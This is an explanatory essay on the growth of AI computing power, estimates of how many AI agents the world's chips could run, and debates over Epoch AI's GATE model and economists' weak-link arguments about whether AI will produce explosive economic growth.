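A single company can also increase its computing power without new factories by taking chips that others would have used. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. At the end of 2025 OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's working AI chips, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Anthropic has since agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, which greatly enlarged its supply without adding to the world's.

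The leading AI companies cannot keep growing faster than the world's total AI computing power indefinitely. If OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of that total and quadruple their computing power every year while the total triples, they will hold 40% in about two and a half years and 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the total. For them to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, starting from around $1 trillion. Growth at the leading companies therefore overstates how fast AI hardware as a whole can expand.

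### How many workers could the chips run?

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's hardware could simulate at most 100 million human workers. Three years of new AI chips may now be enough to run a similar number of AI agents, where an agent is one continuous session of a model that can carry out tasks. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used forecasts of memory shipments to estimate how many chips manufacturers would produce from 2025 through 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once. Together, the chips could run about 33 million to 167 million agents based on the best models. Running day and night, these agents would supply as many hours as 140 million to 700 million employees working 40 hours a week. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents.

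The brain-based method from the 2023 review gives a similar answer. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, manufacturers will sell about 130 million H100 equivalents from 2025 through 2027. If each provides 0.8 times the computation of a human brain, together they will match about 100 million brains.

Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) found in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI alone could run tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. A year later, models could do a wider range of tasks, but still not all of them. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the leading Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*).

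Companies will also use many of the chips for training and experiments. If only a fifth of the chips ran agents for paying customers, a share Li and Bye call conservative, those agents would work as many hours as 28 million to 140 million employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The hardware for a very large AI workforce will therefore probably exist before AI can do most people's whole jobs. For office work, the cost of an AI worker, which was central to the 2023 review, may then matter less than what it can do.

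Estimates based on raw computing speed can also understate growth in the capacity to run agents. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Li's measure includes memory and the connections between chips, which affect how many agents a chip can serve. This growth still depends on new chips, and so on the same memory suppliers.

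### Getting more from the same chips

Better software and training data can make a model more capable without new hardware. Researchers calculate effective compute by multiplying computing power by software efficiency, so it can grow even when the number of chips does not.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to these results. Loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

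This does not mean that OpenAI began to use its chips seven times more efficiently, because loss also falls when a company trains a larger model on more chips. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and a backlog of unused computing power at once. If so, part of the improvement came from hardware OpenAI already had, and the rate of improvement should fall once the backlog is gone. Outsiders cannot separate the effect of using chips more efficiently from the effect of using more chips unless OpenAI publishes how much computation each model used.

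Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss also misses progress from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, isolate the gains from better methods more clearly. They combined public training recipes and datasets from each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models with the same computing budgets. Over the period, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, which is substantial beside the 2.5-fold growth in new chips. But their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, 50 million times less than Grok 4's training, and companies' private methods may have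 improved at a different rate.

Researchers also need chips to test new ideas, so a hardware shortage could slow these gains too. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that AI assistance has already roughly doubled the speed of AI research without running short of computing power. He takes this as evidence against economists who expect a strong bottleneck from the start. He writes that one could still appear later, especially if some improvements work only in very large training runs.

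## What does the GATE model show, and why do many economists disagree?

Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 leaves open how much companies will choose to spend on AI. Its GATE model (short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) calculates how much would be worth spending and how fast the economy would then grow. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a loop in which the world divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary machines and buildings, AI hardware, and research into better chips and software. Hardware and software together determine effective compute. Some of this compute trains larger models, which can do more kinds of work, and the rest runs copies of them as "digital workers". These workers raise output, and part of the extra output buys more hardware.

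An imaginary planner makes all these decisions to maximise the welfare of a typical household over many decades. In the default version, the planner knows in advance how much computing it takes to automate all tasks. That amount is 10^36 effective FLOP, about two billion times the largest training run known in mid-2026, though better software counts towards it. Above a threshold, each tenfold increase in effective computing lets AI do the same additional share of tasks. The hardest tasks take about 30 times as much computing per worker as Erdil and Besiroglu assumed for a human brain, so GATE's assumption is more conservative than the one in their review.

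Better software speeds up the loop sooner than better chips do. A company that doubles the efficiency of its software can do twice as much work with the chips it already has. If chipmakers instead double the speed of new chips, the company gains only as it replaces its old ones. GATE assumes that 30% of chips wear out or become obsolete each year. Replacing that 30% with chips twice as fast would raise total capacity by 30% in the first year, compared with 100% from the software. In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub wrote that he knew of no earlier economic model that made this distinction and that he thought it essential.

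### The price of building quickly

Software gains also avoid adjustment costs, the extra cost of expanding a stock of equipment quickly. Suppose the world adds hardware equal to a fraction x of its existing stock in one year. In GATE, each unit then costs

((1 + ax)^k − 1) / (kax)

times what it would cost if suppliers could expand without friction. The exponent k sets how steeply the cost rises, and a, measured in years, sets how soon it starts to matter. With a = 1 and k = 3, adding as much hardware as already exists (x = 1) costs (8 − 1)/3, or 2.3 times the frictionless price. GATE's defaults, a = 2 and k = 4, are much harsher.

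| New hardware as a share of the existing stock | Cost multiple if a = 1, k = 3 | Cost multiple at GATE's defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 100% | 2.3 | 10 |
| 200% | 4.3 | 39 |
| 900% | 37 | 1,810 |

For ordinary machines and buildings, doubling the stock in a year costs only 1.5 times the frictionless price. Epoch AI set the parameter *a* to two years because chip factories take 1.6 to 2.2 years to build. The exponent was not estimated from data, but reflects a judgement that computing hardware is harder to expand than other equipment.

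Recent history suggests that the default is too high, at least for now. By this formula, tripling the world's AI computing power in 2025 should have cost 39 times the frictionless price. Instead, buyers continued to get more performance per dollar. The formula depends only on how fast the stock of computing power grows, not on its size. Actual costs should move closer to GATE's default as AI grows and runs out of factory space and memory to take from other industries.

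### Limits that the defaults leave out

GATE can include land and other natural inputs that nobody can produce, but their default weight is zero. A hundredfold rise in AI workers and machines then raises output a hundredfold. With a weight of 0.3, the highest GATE allows, output rises only 25-fold (100^0.7). Each machine and digital worker would then produce a quarter as much as before, so the same savings rate would expand their numbers a quarter as fast.

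GATE accounts for energy only through a limit on heat, which caps the world's computing at 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year. That is more than a hundred million times what all the AI chips sold by the end of 2026 could perform. Epoch AI calculated the cap by multiplying 1% of the energy that the Earth gives off each year by the theoretical maximum efficiency of today's type of chip. That 1% is about 80 times humanity's present energy use. The model leaves out the need to build power stations and the wait for grid connections, and Epoch AI acknowledges in the technical paper that including electricity could substantially change the timing.

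GATE also assumes AI can do physical work without robots, which overstates growth, and leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which understates it. It is therefore a poor guide to whether power or land would stop explosive growth, but it is more useful for studying how investment responds to the prospect of automation.

### Fast growth before full automation

In the default simulation, growth exceeds 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, according to Potlogea and Ho. Growth above 30% requires AI that can do 50–70% of tasks. They expected explosive growth from full automation but were surprised to find such large effects so early.

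GATE has three optional settings that slow growth. The first makes investors undervalue research because competitors share its benefits. The second makes investors assume a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks. The third stops workers who lose their jobs to AI from moving to other tasks. With all three on, growth is still 12% a year, about the peak rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies, when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

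In the default simulation, the world economy also grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call "extremely unlikely". Epoch AI's guide to the model says that the results are conditional on the assumptions and are not Epoch AI's own forecasts. It also warns that the software sometimes fails to find the planner's best choice.

In their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of such growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. GATE still produced 10% growth by 2030 with the most pessimistic settings they could enter. They objected that a useful planning tool should at least allow for a future without a take-off. Their objection weakens Potlogea and Ho's claim that fast growth is a robust result, because GATE assumes that enough computing will eventually automate every task, and changing the other settings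 mostly changes how soon that happens.

Benzell and Fradkin also criticise GATE for treating every pair of tasks as equally easy to substitute, so that trimming hedges and driving a bus are related in the same way as washing hair and cutting it. Golub mainly objects that this relationship stays fixed over time. An AI system that helps experienced staff today might supervise or replace them later, and he thinks this could change the model's main predictions. He also dislikes the idea of accumulating labour, because only algorithms and chips accumulate, and companies switch the "workers" on and off as needed. This last objection is mostly about wording, because GATE does count the computing that each digital worker needs.

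### What investors actually spend

GATE's planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, so getting AI that could do their jobs even a few years sooner would be worth an enormous investment.

Actual investment was far lower. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put total capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at $381 billion in 2025, about one sixty-sixth of the planner's figure, and estimate that it will reach $1.09 trillion in 2027. The gap in hardware would be much smaller, because at GATE's default adjustment costs, spending 66 times as much on chips in a year would buy only three to four times as many.

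Potlogea and Ho could not fully explain the gap. Making investors undervalue research barely changed the planner's first-year spending, and adding uncertainty about automation lowered it only from 24% to 15% of world output. They think the result is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but add that investors may know of problems GATE leaves out.

Financing is one such problem. The planner can divert a quarter of world output without borrowing it or persuading shareholders, but companies must raise the money and earn it back. Wachter and Wachter write that the five companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their investment. Spending in 2027 would equal 3.4% of US GDP, more than twice the roughly 1.5% reached at the peak of the late-1990s telecommunications boom. That boom left companies with networks that too few customers wanted. The five companies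 could also be overbuilding because each expects to win customers that only one of them can have.

Investors also seem to have learned about AI's value gradually, whereas GATE's planner knows it from the start. Wachter and Wachter point out that in a standard model with adjustment costs, investment jumps when an opportunity appears and then slows. Spending growth at the five companies instead sped up, from 51% in 2024 to 69% in 2025, and their forecasts imply a 98% rise in 2026.

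If the companies are right on average, their spending can be used to forecast growth. Wachter and Wachter calculate that investment on this scale through 2027 makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector has risen about 2.7-fold. AI would then add a total of between 5 and 58 percentage points to GDP growth by 2030, depending on whether similar jumps follow. The top of that range is about 12% a year over four years. Investors are therefore counting on much more growth than most economists expect, but not on explosive growth this decade.

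### The economists' case: weak links

Daron Acemoglu's estimate is among the lowest. In 2024 he used evidence on which tasks AI could help with and how much money it would save to estimate that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. His estimate concerns the generative AI of that time, so it has little bearing on AI that could do whole jobs.

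*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) presents a more serious challenge because it allows machines to take over every task eventually. Its argument depends on weak links, which are tasks that are needed for output and that other tasks cannot easily replace. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth would speed up substantially only after machines had taken over the vast majority of these weak links.

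Jones and Tonetti begin with US data for private business since 1950 and for five industries, including farming, computers and retail. They split productivity growth into improvements in machines, improvements in workers, and everything else. This requires knowing which tasks firms automated and when. No statistical agency records this, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it, a step they call "heroic". They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks on which labour is most expensive.

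They find that machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks each performed. Automation therefore helped mainly by moving work from people to machines, which improve faster. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, productivity growth in private business up to 2023 would have been 87% lower, even with the same improvements in machines.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with a model in which automation produces new ideas and new ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth accelerates until incomes become infinite around 2060. In that case growth reaches 13% by 2040, according to *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post that criticises the paper for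 setting the arrival of automation too late.

These dates could easily shift. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, put a possible explosion about 75 years away. In their March draft, they warn that the numbers may still change. The historical finding about moving work to machines depends less on the simulation, but it does rely on ChatGPT's estimates.

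### Where the models disagree

GATE and Jones and Tonetti's model contain the same ceiling on growth. Suppose AI does most tasks in unlimited quantities, people still do a fraction f of them, and everyone moves to those remaining tasks. Compared with an economy in which people do everything, output can rise at most by a factor of

f^((1 − p)/p)

as long as ordinary capital keeps pace. The substitution parameter, p, is negative, and the further it is below zero, the harder it is for one task to replace another. If f is 0.1 and p is −1, the limit is 100-fold. Tenfold comes from having ten times as many people on each remaining task, and another tenfold comes from removing the other nine tenths of tasks as bottlenecks. If workers could not move, output could rise only tenfold.

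| Tasks that people still do | Limit at GATE's default (p = −0.65) | Limit if p = −1 | Limit at Jones and Tonetti's value (p = −2.33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.5 times | 2 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 4 times | 2.7 times |
| 10% | 350 times | 100 times | 27 times |
| 1% | 120,000 times | 10,000 times | 720 times |

With 30% of tasks automated, output can rise at most 2.5-fold. At 20% a year, GATE's early growth would reach that ceiling in five years, and it could continue at that rate only if AI kept taking over more tasks.

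Both values of p come from studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers. Epoch AI took a middle value from such studies and applied it to tasks. Jones and Tonetti argue that the studies overstate how easily one task can replace another, because they partly measure firms automating more tasks when labour becomes expensive. Jones and Tonetti therefore chose a lower value, and their reasoning on this point is better than Epoch AI's.

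They also point out that computing power has grown enormously while its share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%. Their theory predicts such a fall when something becomes abundant and the tasks around it do not. This is good evidence that more of the same computing becomes less valuable, but weaker evidence about AI, which could take over some of those surrounding tasks.

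Still, even at Jones and Tonetti's value, output could rise 27-fold with 10% of tasks left to automate, enough for 12 years of growth at 30%. How quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks therefore matters more than the exact value of p. Epoch AI wrote in its announcement of *GATE* (2025) that, even under conservative assumptions, the model projects enough computing power within two decades to automate most tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, people still do important tasks 50 years from now.

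Potlogea and Ho replied to the argument about bottlenecks in 2025, before Jones and Tonetti's paper appeared. They found that even much stricter bottlenecks usually failed to prevent a large acceleration in GATE, and said that adding ever more of them risked building a chosen answer into the model. They find it hard to understand economists who are confident that growth will stay slow, but they also reject near-certainty that it will explode. Their reply shows that bottlenecks need not prevent fast growth if AI quickly learns to do nearly everything, an assumption their critics doubt.

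*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Dominic Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement to what growth models leave out. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve every task through a single common stock of knowledge, but real companies would have a strong incentive to direct research at the tasks holding them back. The model's parameters are also based on decades of past data, so they barely reflect how fast AI has improved in the last few years. Coey suggests adding digital workers as a separate input that investment can expand. Machines in the model can already replace people wherever the machines are productive enough, so this change would speed up growth only if digital workers could take over the remaining tasks sooner.

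Coey acknowledges that his proposals are not yet a working model. GATE has the digital workers he asks for but leaves out AI's effect on research outside computing, which Jones and Tonetti include. Predicted growth would probably be faster if GATE included that effect, or if Jones and Tonetti's model included digital workers. Adding robots and power stations to GATE would make its predicted growth slower.
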